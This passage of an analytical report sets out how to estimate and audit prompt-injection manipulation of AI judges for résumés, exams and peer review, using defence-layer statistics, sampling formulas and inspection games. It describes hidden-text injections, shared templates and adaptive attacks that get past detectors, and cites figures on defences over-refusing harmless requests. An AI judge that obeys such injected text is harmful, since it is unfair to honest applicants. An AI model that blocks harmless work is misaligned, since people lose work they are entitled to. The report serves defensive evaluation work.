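Combining different kinds of check therefore seems more useful than adding another model. But Yang's data are not enough to establish that the rules and the models fail independently, and nobody adapted the attacks to them. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in one of the three collections. In an evaluation, checks that look very different can still miss the same attacks. For example, white-text rules and OCR both miss visible requests.

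A better score for one layer may not help the whole system. Yang added rules that cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three models had let through.

Layers can fail together because some attacks are hard for all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers against jailbreaks and found that differences in attack difficulty explained 71% of the association among most pairs. Engineers had the same problem long before language models. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* that separately developed versions of a program do not fail independently. In a calculation for three components cited in *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures*, each component could be allowed to fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only 0.5% once shared causes were included.

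The safest approach is to run the same attempts through the whole chain and count how many get past it. Without this test, the organisation should assume that the chain stops no more than its best single layer does.

The judge's own resistance is in effect one more layer, so f has the same problem. Suppose authors copied 80 of the 100 attempts from social media and developed the other 20 by practising on a similar model. The defences stop 95% of the copied attempts and 20% of the practised ones, so they still stop 80% overall. If copied attempts flip 10% of verdicts and practised ones flip 50%, testing the judge without its defences would give an f of 18% and a prediction of 3.6 false acceptances. The correct figure is 8.4, because 16 of the 20 attempts that get through are practised ones. Testers should therefore measure f only on attempts that have passed the defences.

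### Test results are not upper limits

A laboratory success rate applies only to the attacks in the test. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a guard model let through 3% of attacks by one method and 19% by another, although the second method had about a thirtieth of the search budget. If 30% of the attacks that passed the guard flipped the verdict, 100 attempts would produce an expected 0.9 false acceptances with the first method and 5.7 with the second. The measured rate can also depend on the length of the test. Deep and colleagues found that prompt sandwiching failed in 0.4% of attempts over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277.

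A tester can allow for a small sample by using an upper limit for the miss rate. If the defences miss 20 of 100 test attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that the true miss rate for attempts of that kind is below about 28%. Using 28% instead of 20% raises the estimate from six false acceptances to 8.4.

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) used limits of this type to choose instructions for language-model detectors. Every detector they certified stayed within its target on new examples from the same source. The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of attacks changes, and it never covers adaptive attackers. A detector with instructions from a standard optimisation method missed 37% of attacks in the ordinary test, but 80% when the attacker could try each one up to 40 times. One of the certified detectors missed at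 most 7% even with 100 tries, but it blocked 42% of harmless texts in the ordinary test.

### Attempts become more common when they pay

Reports on hiring give very different values for a. The Independent reports that the hiring platform Greenhouse found tricks such as AI prompts in 1% of applications. The staffing company ManpowerGroup detected hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scanned with its AI system. In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 41% of US job seekers admitted using prompt injections or hidden text. This is a share of people, who may each have sent many honest applications, so it is not an estimate of a.

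Barach's figure of 1% of résumés with hidden injections comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose detector flagged 2,030 of 196,682 résumés. They call this a lower bound because the detector misses some hidden text, but the detector also raises false alarms. For 62,029 of the résumés, they had results from two detectors and checked samples by hand. Their figures imply that at least one detector correctly found hidden text in about 724 of these, or 1.2%. They found none in a sample of 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged, but a sample that small cannot rule out a rate of about 3%. The true share could therefore be about 4%.

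Most of the hidden text consisted of keywords or claimed experience. Instructions made up 9.5% of the cases in one dataset and 4.3% in the other, so about 4 to 11 résumés in every 10,000 contained a hidden instruction. An estimate for prompt injection should use this lower rate. An employer who wants to count everyone who gains from hidden text should use the 1% rate and measure separately how often keywords change a verdict.

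The share also changes over time. In Zhang and colleagues' longer dataset, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. They suspect that publicity encouraged applicants at first, and that fear of detection later put some off. The number of cases can still grow while the share falls. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports a sevenfold rise in cases between July 2024 and November 2025, when the share in the newer dataset fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%.

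An author who cares only about the outcome will try an injection if

chance of success × gain > chance of being caught × penalty

In the running example, an attempt in a weak submission succeeds at most about 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4). If the organisation penalises every attempt it stops, an attempt is worthwhile only if the gain is at least ten times the penalty. If it quietly deletes hidden text and judges the rest as usual, a failed attempt brings the author no penalty, so even a small chance of success is worth taking. Better cleaning can therefore reduce p without discouraging attempts.

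### A normal year and a year with a shared method

If the 100 attempts in the example succeed or fail independently, the number of false acceptances will usually fall between 2 and 11. But the attempts may not be independent, because authors copy from one another. The 18 manuscripts listed in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* contain only six different wordings, one of which appears in seven manuscripts. Job applicants can find videos and free templates, and Kingery reports that some may use a template without knowing it contains hidden text.

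Suppose that in one year a method that works against this judge spreads online, and 300 more authors use it. It gets past the defences 90% of the time and flips 60% of the verdicts it reaches. That produces 162 false acceptances, or 168 with the usual six. If this happens one year in ten, the long-run average is about 22 a year, but nine of the ten years have about six false acceptances and the other has 168.

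An organisation that plans for 22 will be unprepared for the bad year, so it should report the normal and bad years separately. *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing risks from AI agents, similarly considers both the easiest single route for an attacker and the total risk across all routes.

A fixed number of places limits how many injections can succeed. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that an injection helped a résumé less as more of its competitors contained one, and hardly at all once about 80% did. This limit does not help honest applicants. If the 168 authors competed for 50 grants, most would fail, but they could still take every grant.

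The organisation can make a bad year less likely by searching all submissions for repeated wording and repeated ways of hiding instructions before it releases any results, instead of waiting until it first detects an injection.

### What each kind of error costs

When places are limited, each false acceptance also displaces an applicant who should have been accepted, so six false acceptances mean 12 wrong verdicts. A false acceptance takes nothing directly from anyone else if people pass or fail against a fixed mark.

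A stricter detector prevents false acceptances but may reject honest authors. Suppose it raises the share of attempts stopped from 80% to 95%, which cuts the false acceptances from 6 to 1.5. It also raises the share of honest submissions it flags from 0.5% to 3%, or about 248 more people. If the organisation rejects everyone flagged, the cost depends heavily on how many of them deserved acceptance:

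- In an exam that 80% of honest candidates deserve to pass, the change causes about 198 more false rejections and prevents 4.5 false acceptances. It is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is at least 44 times as bad as a false rejection.
- In a competition with 50 grants for 10,000 applicants, only about one of the 248 would have won a grant. The stricter detector is probably better here, although the organisation would be wrongly treating all 248 as cheats.

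Real detectors can be much worse than this. Zhang and colleagues tried Data Sentinel on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. It caught 87 of those, but only 0.9% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged more than 9,000 résumés without hidden text.

False alarms also accumulate across layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from separate tests that their seven layers would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the assembled system refused 83%. An organisation should therefore test the whole chain with honest submissions as well as attacks.

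Sending flagged submissions to a person avoids most of these false rejections. At ten minutes each, 248 extra checks would take about 41 hours. But this stops a flagged attempt only if the person recognises it. One of the models in Yang's test missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if its referrals to a person counted as caught, and 9.8% if they did not.

The harm also depends on whether the organisation can reverse the verdict. An exam board can re-mark a script and correct the grade, but a funder may be unable to recover a grant that the winner has spent. According to The Star (2025), some prompts in résumés are found only after they have got through. If later checks find half of the six false acceptances before the results become final, three remain.

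### A one-page form

The form below gives a low, a likely and a high value for each uncertain number, with written reasons, as in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). A second person should review the form. In a trial of that method, the researchers replaced three estimates and the reasons for them with false ones, and warned an expert that some values might be false. In all three cases, the expert's comments pointed towards the original estimate.

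The values are again illustrative. Multiplying all the low or all the high values exaggerates the range, because the inputs are unlikely to reach their extremes together. Both results should still appear on the form, since a high result shows which input needs better evidence.

| Entry | Low, likely, high | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions in the period | 10,000 | Count from the submission system |
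| Share with an attempt | 0.3%, 1%, 5% | Scan of every file, with planted test files to show what the scan misses |
| Share of attempts that get through | 10%, 20%, 60% | Adaptive test of the whole chain, with a confidence limit |
| Share of those that flip | 10%, 30%, 60% | Test at the real pass mark, using attempts that got through and a realistic mix of weak and strong texts |
| False acceptances in a normal year | 0.3, 6, 180 | The four entries above, multiplied |
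| False acceptances in a year with a shared method | 60, 168, 546 | Test of the best attack found; assumes that a further 1%, 3% or 10% of authors copy it |
| Honest submissions wrongly flagged | 20, 50, 300 | Run of the whole chain on clean submissions from the same source |
| Honest authors displaced | None with a fixed pass mark; one per false acceptance with fixed places | Rules of the exam or competition |
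| Time left to reverse a verdict | 14, 30, 60 days | Appeal rules and the date when places or payments become final |
| Date of the next estimate | Within a year, or after any change to the model, prompt, file converter or defences | Change log and reports of new methods |

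## Choosing how many verdicts people re-check, and which

An organisation that estimates six false acceptances in 10,000 verdicts still does not know which six they are, and the estimate may be wrong. To learn more, it needs people to judge some of the submissions again. The verdicts they re-check are the audit sample. Its size should depend on its purpose, because 300 checks can be ample for one purpose and nearly useless for another. An organisation may want to limit how high the error rate could be, find and correct particular bad verdicts, or convince authors that an injection is not worth the risk.

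### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a share p of all verdicts is wrong, and someone re-checks n verdicts at random. The chance of finding no error is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that a clean sample could plausibly hide is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If people re-check 300 verdicts and find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1% (the rule of three). But 1% of 10,000 verdicts is 100 errors, far more than the six in the running example.

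If the sample contains errors, the 3 becomes about 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One error in 300 checks is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.6%.

Finding no errors in a small sample does not rule out many errors in the rest. For example, *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of how researchers design benchmarks, left out 980,323 of the publications it started from. Its author reviewed 200 of these and found none that belonged in the survey. If the 200 had been a simple random sample, there could still have been almost 15,000 eligible publications among the rest.

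The rule of three also assumes that checkers recognise every wrong verdict. If they recognise only 60% of them, the limit becomes 3 / (0.6 × n), or about 1.7% for 300 clean checks.

The sample will often contain errors unrelated to injection. To count manipulated verdicts separately, a checker who finds a wrong verdict should look for an injection in the submission. If there is one, the judge should assess the submission several times with the injection and several times without it.

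### Finding the six bad verdicts

Suppose people check n verdicts at random from a pool of M, of which B are bad, and recognise a share s of the bad ones they see. Each bad verdict has a chance of about s × n / M of being found. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

c = 1 − (1 − s × n / M)^B

and the number of checks needed for a given c is

n = (M / s) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/B))

The table uses six bad verdicts, a 95% chance of finding at least one, and ten minutes per check.

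| Pool | Share recognised | Checks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 verdicts | 100% | 3,930 | 655 |
| 2,500 favourable verdicts | 100% | 980 | 163 |
| 2,500 favourable verdicts | 60% | 1,640 | 273 |

Leaving out the unfavourable verdicts saves three quarters of the work and misses no false acceptances, since every false acceptance is a favourable verdict.

Even so, the 980 checks would find an average of only 2.4 of the six bad verdicts and leave 3.6 in place, as would the 1,640 checks with 60% recognition. Finding a bad verdict also takes more checks as the defences improve, because fewer bad verdicts remain. With perfect recognition, about 120 checks would be enough to find one if there were 60 among the 2,500, but it would take about 1,580 if there were three and 2,375 if there were only one.

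Sampling can therefore measure rare manipulation but does not remove it. Checking every favourable verdict would take about 417 hours in this example and would remove only the manipulation that the checkers recognise. If they recognised 60% of it, an average of 2.4 of the six cases would remain. A second full check by different people would leave about one if their mistakes were independent of the first group's, but some injections are probably hard for everyone to spot.

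Checking every favourable verdict takes much less time when few submissions can succeed. If 10,000 applicants compete for 50 grants, even spending two hours on each of the 50 favourable verdicts would take only 100 hours. If the funder disqualifies a winner, it should also check the applicant who takes the vacant place.

### Checking more where the risk is higher

An organisation usually has some idea which verdicts are more likely to be bad. It might look for small differences between the page and the extracted text, or a score far above the author's earlier marks. In stratified sampling, the organisation divides the verdicts into groups and chooses a separate sampling rate for each.

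Suppose 400 of the 2,500 favourable verdicts have a warning sign, and people check all 400 plus a random 420 of the other 2,100. The table compares this with two other ways of using the 820 checks, assuming that people recognise every bad verdict they check.

| How the organisation selects 820 verdicts | Found on average if four of the six have a warning sign | Found on average if authors have learned to avoid the signs |
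|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All 400 with a warning sign, 420 others at random | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Only the 820 that look most suspicious | At least 4 | 0 |

The mixed sample does well if the warning signs work and still finds something if they don't.

To estimate the total number of bad verdicts from such a sample, the organisation has to weight the results. Each of the 420 random checks represents five verdicts, so one bad verdict among them counts as five. If the 400 contain four bad verdicts and the other 2,100 contain two, the estimate will be 4, 9 or 14, depending on whether the random checks find none, one or both of those two. The average over many audits would be six, the correct total, but no single audit would give that figure.

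*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also varies the chance of selection within each group, in proportion to how informative each case is likely to be. The grouping limits the damage if the risk scores are unreliable. Simple random sampling is also right on average, but its estimates vary widely when errors are rare.

Weighting can produce badly wrong estimates if the risk scores miss a whole type of error. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested a method for estimating rare failures by sampling under conditions that make them more common. It worked for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000, where the same number of checks on ordinary samples usually found no failures. But when the method's samples contained few of the failures that mattered, some estimates were far too low. Others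 were far too high because a single rare failure received an enormous weight. Only comparison with a much larger reference set revealed the missing failures, so an auditor without one could not have known which estimates to distrust.

People also need to re-check a small random sample of the unfavourable verdicts, because injections and detectors can cause false rejections too. Even if they re-check 300 of the 7,500 unfavourable verdicts and find no errors, there could still be about 75 false rejections, so authors also need a right of appeal.

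### Why some checks must stay random

Authors can evade a fixed selection rule once they work it out. If an exam board re-checks every mark above 8, an author can ask the judge for an 8. Economists and mathematicians study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who may break the rules and tries to avoid inspection.

A simple version shows how many checks deterrence needs. Suppose an injection has already produced a false acceptance worth G to its author. The organisation re-checks each favourable verdict with probability q, and the checker recognises the problem with probability s. An author who is caught loses the acceptance and pays a penalty L. The attempt is not worthwhile if

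q × s × L ≥ (1 − q × s) × G

which means

q ≥ G / (s × (G + L))

If the penalty is four times the gain and checkers recognise 60% of bad verdicts, the organisation has to re-check a third of the favourable verdicts. If the penalty equals the gain, it has to re-check 83%. With no penalty beyond losing the acceptance, even re-checking every favourable verdict is not enough, because the author still has a 40% chance of keeping the acceptance. The formula simplifies by assuming that authors know these numbers and care only about the average outcome. Penalties for attempts that the defences stop would reduce the number of checks needed.

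People must also believe that the organisation will keep checking. If the checks deter everyone, they will find nothing, and a manager may want to stop them to save money. Authors who expect this will start trying prompt injection again. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, therefore stress the role of leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. An exam board could announce the penalty and the minimum share it will re-check, but keep its warning signs secret. It could then draw the random sample after the submission deadline, so that nobody knows in advance who will be in it.

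An employer that accepts applications all year should also spread its checks over the year. If it uses up the budget by June, anyone who injects a prompt into a July application runs no risk of a human check.

The best allocation of re-checks is harder to work out when authors can cheat in several ways. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) gives each feature that people can manipulate its own audit rate, and finds that the problem becomes hard when they can cheat through overlapping features. For example, a CV may contain both invented experience and an instruction to the model, either of which could raise the same score. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal policies for related problems but leaves open how to handle unreliable or incomplete checks. Human re-checks are often both, so an organisation should treat such calculations as rough guides.

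### Do audits deter people?

The best-known field evidence comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), which studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before construction began that the government would definitely audit their project. The others faced the usual audit chance of about 4%. The study's engineers later dug samples from the roads and estimated what each road had cost.

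In the villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in those that expected one. The effect ranged from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method of analysis, and Olken settled on about eight. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the effect, rather than anything the auditors did on site, because the effect was about the same in villages audited during construction as in those audited only after the study had measured the spending.

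Even when an audit was guaranteed, about a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as incomplete receipts, and prosecutions were rare. The audits had a larger effect where the village head would soon face re-election. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine.

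The experiment supports announcing audits in advance, but it compared a 4% chance of being audited with near certainty, so it provides little evidence about the effect of re-checking a third of all verdicts. Audits may be a stronger deterrent here, because a hidden instruction is much better evidence of misconduct than a missing receipt. The extra jobs for relatives suggest that if an organisation audits only for injections, some authors would probably turn to wording tuned to please the judge, which is much harder to punish.

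Small audits looked more promising in a simulation in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), where randomly checking a few claims kept reports about as accurate as full audits did. The participants were simulated agents, so this is weak evidence about students or job applicants. An employer could test deterrence directly by telling a random half of its applicants about the checks and then scanning all the applications for injections.

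### Testing the checkers with seeded cases

The 60% recognition rate in these calculations is an assumption. An organisation can measure the real rate by preparing submissions with a known bad verdict (seeded cases) and mixing them in with the ones people re-check. The best seeds are weak submissions from earlier years, with an added injection that gets past the defences and makes the judge accept them.

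If checkers recognise 30 of 50 seeds, their estimated recognition rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 45% to 74%. Finding one of the six bad verdicts could then take from about 1,330 to 2,180 checks, rather than 1,640. The estimated rate also applies only to injections like those in the seeds.

Seeds may also encourage checkers to pay attention. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Rahman that occasional, deliberately arranged violations can keep a monitor honest when monitoring takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor sees. For a similar purpose, the paper itself uses hidden random reviews of outputs that an auditor has not flagged. Without them, the person in charge would never learn what the auditor had missed.

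Someone outside the checking team should keep the list of seeds and remove the seeds before the organisation releases any results, because a seed could otherwise take a real applicant's place. The estimated error rate must also exclude the seeds, since the organisation planted those errors itself.

### What lawyers learned from sampling the discard pile

Lawyers have long faced a similar sampling problem in lawsuits where one side must search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents, and people read only those near the top. In an elusion test, the lawyers check a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed. They then calculate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found.

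O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared this test with a more thorough one in a real Irish case, using 169,000 documents and ten experienced barristers. For five topics, the elusion test put recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the thorough test did, with the largest gap being 91% against 55%. For a sixth topic, it put recall 14 points too low. The researchers included the developers of a tool that competes with the product whose recommended test they criticised, so they were not neutral.

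They identify two main problems with the elusion test. It assumes that people classified every document they read correctly, and the people checking the unread pile know that it is supposed to contain nothing relevant. Having someone independent check the same elusion samples did not reliably solve this. When they did, the recall estimate fell in two of the five topics, rose in two and stayed the same in one. Which documents were sampled therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as who checked them.

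*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from the e-discovery association ACEDS, uses invented numbers to show how large the error can be. Reviewers mark 250,000 of five million documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave four million unread. Checking only the unread pile gives a recall of 76%. Checking all three piles reveals many reviewer mistakes, which lower the figure to 37%. The article also cites a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample gave a recall of 100% and a blind sample of the whole collection gave 64%.

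A court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court, N.D. Illinois, 2018) sets out a better procedure. It requires a sample of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody read. An expert reviews them as a single set, without knowing which group each document came from or how anyone had classified it. The general reason is that an estimate of recall is valid only if the new assessments are independent of the process under test (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024, *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*).

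In an evaluation, the unread submissions are those that no defence flagged. If an exam board samples only these, it will miss the injections that a detector flagged but a busy member of staff cleared. It should also sample the flagged submissions that people cleared and those they confirmed as attacks, and mix the three groups. The board can then estimate what share of injections its checks find and how many honest authors it has accused.

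### Combining a few human verdicts with many machine ones

People can re-check only a few hundred verdicts, while a model can judge all 10,000 submissions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. The method takes the model's average over the many unchecked cases and corrects it by the model's average error on the few cases that people have checked:

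estimate = model's average on unchecked cases − (model's average − people's average on checked cases)

Suppose a judge accepts 25% of 9,600 unchecked submissions. In a random sample of 400 others, the judge accepts 104 (26%) and people accept 88 (22%). The estimated share that deserves acceptance is 25% − (26% − 22%), or 21%. If the judge and the people disagree on 32 of the 400, the 95% margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points. The human verdicts alone would give a margin of 4.1 points, and reducing it to 2.9 would take about 800 of them, twice as many.

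The method works even if the model is inaccurate or biased. But the basic version requires the checked and unchecked submissions to come from the same population, and the model must not have learned from the checked ones. An exam board would break the first condition by checking only suspicious scripts, and the second by using the 400 checked scripts to improve the judge's prompt.

A poor model can make the original method less precise than using human verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the model's verdicts count. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human verdicts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the method to evaluation and notes that for any fixed λ the estimate is still right on average, even if the model is biased.

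None of this helps much when only six of 10,000 verdicts have been manipulated. A random sample of 400 misses all six 78% of the time, and the correction then doesn't account for the manipulation at all. If a second model predicts which verdicts are bad, and neither it nor the people find any, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero. The rule of three is a much better guide in that case.

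Another method measures the judge's error rates once and reuses them. *Sensitivity* is the share of deserving submissions that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of undeserving ones that it rejects. The correction is

deserving share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these two rates from a calibration set that both people and the judge have assessed. But the rates may differ for the submissions the judge assesses later. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to a set of biology questions and found that the same judge marked one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Using a single correction for both gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

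Prompt injection causes this kind of change. Suppose 20% of candidates deserve to pass, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% on honest scripts. The judge passes 26%, and the formula correctly returns 20%. Now suppose a shared injection method adds 168 false acceptances. The judge passes 27.7%, and the formula returns 22.1%. Because the formula divides the increase by 0.8, it counts the 168 manipulated passes as 210 extra deserving candidates.

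*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that can estimate separate error rates for different groups. This would help if the organisation could put the manipulated submissions in a separate group, but to do that it would need to have already found them.

### When to stop and when to re-check everything

The organisation should write its stopping rule before anyone sees the results. Suppose an exam board can tolerate manipulation in fewer than 1% of its 2,500 favourable verdicts, or fewer than 25, and seeded cases suggest that its checkers recognise 60%. The formula for finding at least one bad verdict gives a sample of about 470, which would take 78 hours. The board could then proceed as follows:

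1. Re-check 470 favourable verdicts at random, as well as any with warning signs.
2. If the random sample contains no manipulated verdict, stop.
3. If it contains one, correct it and search every submission for the same wording and hiding method. Then re-check another 470 at random from the favourable verdicts that nobody has checked yet.
4. If the second sample is clean, stop. If either sample brings the number of manipulated verdicts found at random to two or more, re-check every favourable verdict.

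If there are 25 manipulated verdicts, this rule will wrongly stop the re-checking a little under 6% of the time. If there are six, it will lead to a full re-check about a third of the time. In a year when 168 authors succeed with a shared method, a full re-check is practically certain.

The board must not keep adding small samples until one meets the target, because each extra look is another chance to pass by luck. Jawad and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested many detector prompts on the same data, so they divided the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of prompts. An audit with three planned looks can divide it by three. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes about 4.1, so a limit of 1% requires 410 clean checks instead of 300. If no prompt met the target, Jawad and colleagues' procedure certified none. An exam board that can't meet its own target should likewise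 hold the results instead of relaxing the target.

Some events justify a full re-check whatever the sample contains:

- Checkers recognise clearly fewer seeded cases than the sample size assumed.
- A method that works against this judge appears online before the deadline.
- The provider changes the model, or someone changes the prompt or file converter, while marking is under way.
- The share of favourable verdicts jumps without another explanation. An extra 168 passes would raise it from 25% to 26.7%, about four times the typical random variation, though a stronger group of candidates could have the same effect. Six extra passes would be invisible.

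The type of error matters as well as the number. In the chicken case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois declined to treat any level of recall as decisive and also asked how new and important the missed documents were. If many were important, the review had to continue and the parties had to repeat the test. Similarly, an injection that got past every defence by an unfamiliar method deserves a wider search than one copied from an old social media post.

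The board also needs enough time for a full re-check before the results become final. Four people each working 30 hours a week would need about three and a half weeks to re-check all 2,500 favourable verdicts.

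## Making sure the human check is a real one

The 60% recognition rate assumed in the last section depends on how the organisation sets up the check. A person can catch a manipulated verdict by noticing the injection, or by judging the submission independently and reaching a different result. Someone who starts from the judge's verdict and looks for a reason to change it may do neither.

### Why people accept a wrong verdict

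Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by confirming an inflated mark. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, for example by not reading the extracted text of a file that the detector passed. Anchoring is a related effect, in which people rely too heavily on the first figure they see. An examiner who has seen the judge's 8 may give a 7 to an essay they would otherwise have given a 4.

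Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in them. Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules. An inflated mark is closest to the last kind, because a checker has to apply the rubric to see that an 8 is too high.

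Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They let more errors through than those who only had to click "incorrect", but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A re-check exists to catch wrong verdicts, though, and a form that requires extra work only from people who overrule the judge will probably discourage them from overruling it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without one.

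A small experiment on AI coding agents is closer to the task of checking submissions that have already passed every defence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automated checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a checker's confidence is poor evidence that a verdict is right.

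The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Feedback, practice or both may have helped. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That 1 of 11 comes from six people and is far below the 39% that participants caught before seeing a visible failure, so fading alertness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

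Neither experiment used verdicts that an injection had changed, so neither can replace a test with seeded cases.

### Rare cases are easier to miss

Six manipulated verdicts among 2,500 favourable ones is about one in 400. Targets in cancer screening and baggage checks are similarly rare, at well below 1%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. People miss rare targets more often than common ones. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Training does not remove the effect, which also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

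An exam board could therefore overestimate how well its checkers recognise injections if it tested them on a batch in which half the scripts contained one. If their recognition rate fell from 93% in the test to 70% in real work, as in Wolfe's experiment, the board would need about a third more checks than it had planned.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried several obvious remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attribute most misses to wandering attention. A compulsory minimum time per file may therefore achieve little by itself. Short runs with many seeded cases and immediate feedback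 look more promising, provided that someone confirms each finding before accusing an author.

These experiments concern visual search, so they apply best to a person looking for hidden text. They apply less well to marking an essay from scratch, because every essay needs a mark and the marker is not waiting for a rare event. This is a good reason to let software do most of the searching and have people judge quality.

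### What happened when reviewers used models

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, studied 28,028 peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024. They used a detector of AI-written text to estimate that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were on average 0.14 points higher than those in human reviews of the same papers.

The researchers then matched papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with similar papers that had none. The scores from the other reviewers were identical within each pair. An AI-assisted review raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points overall and by 4.9 points for borderline papers. The matching controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Generous or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use a model, which could explain part of the effect.

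A randomised experiment at ICML 2026 found that allowing reviewers limited help from language models had almost no effect on decisions. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared 1,686 papers whose reviewers could not use models with 15,191 whose reviewers could use them in a limited way. The conference accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, and the mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6.

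This result does not rule out the earlier one. The permissive policy allowed models to explain papers and polish reviews but not to judge the papers, and many reviewers broke the rules. In a further comparison of randomly assigned reviewers, a detector classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. If that 13-percentage-point gap is the true difference in use, an effect of 0.14 points per assisted review would change the average by about 0.02 points, too little for the experiment to detect.

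In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested a different arrangement at ICLR 2025. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a model commented on any vague, mistaken or rude passages. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of a control group. The model gave no verdict and did not see the scores, so the 26.6% does not measure deference to a model's verdict. Neither the average change in scores nor the acceptance rate differed significantly between the groups.

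It therefore looks safer for people to judge first and a model to then comment on their reasoning than for people to approve the model's review. But the model at ICLR also read text extracted from the paper's PDF, so a hidden instruction could still have influenced its comments.

### How often people disagree with one another

A checker may disagree with the judge for reasons unrelated to manipulation. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how the organisers of NeurIPS 2014 had two separate committees review 170 of the 1,678 submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021 and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

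| Result | 2014 | 2021 |
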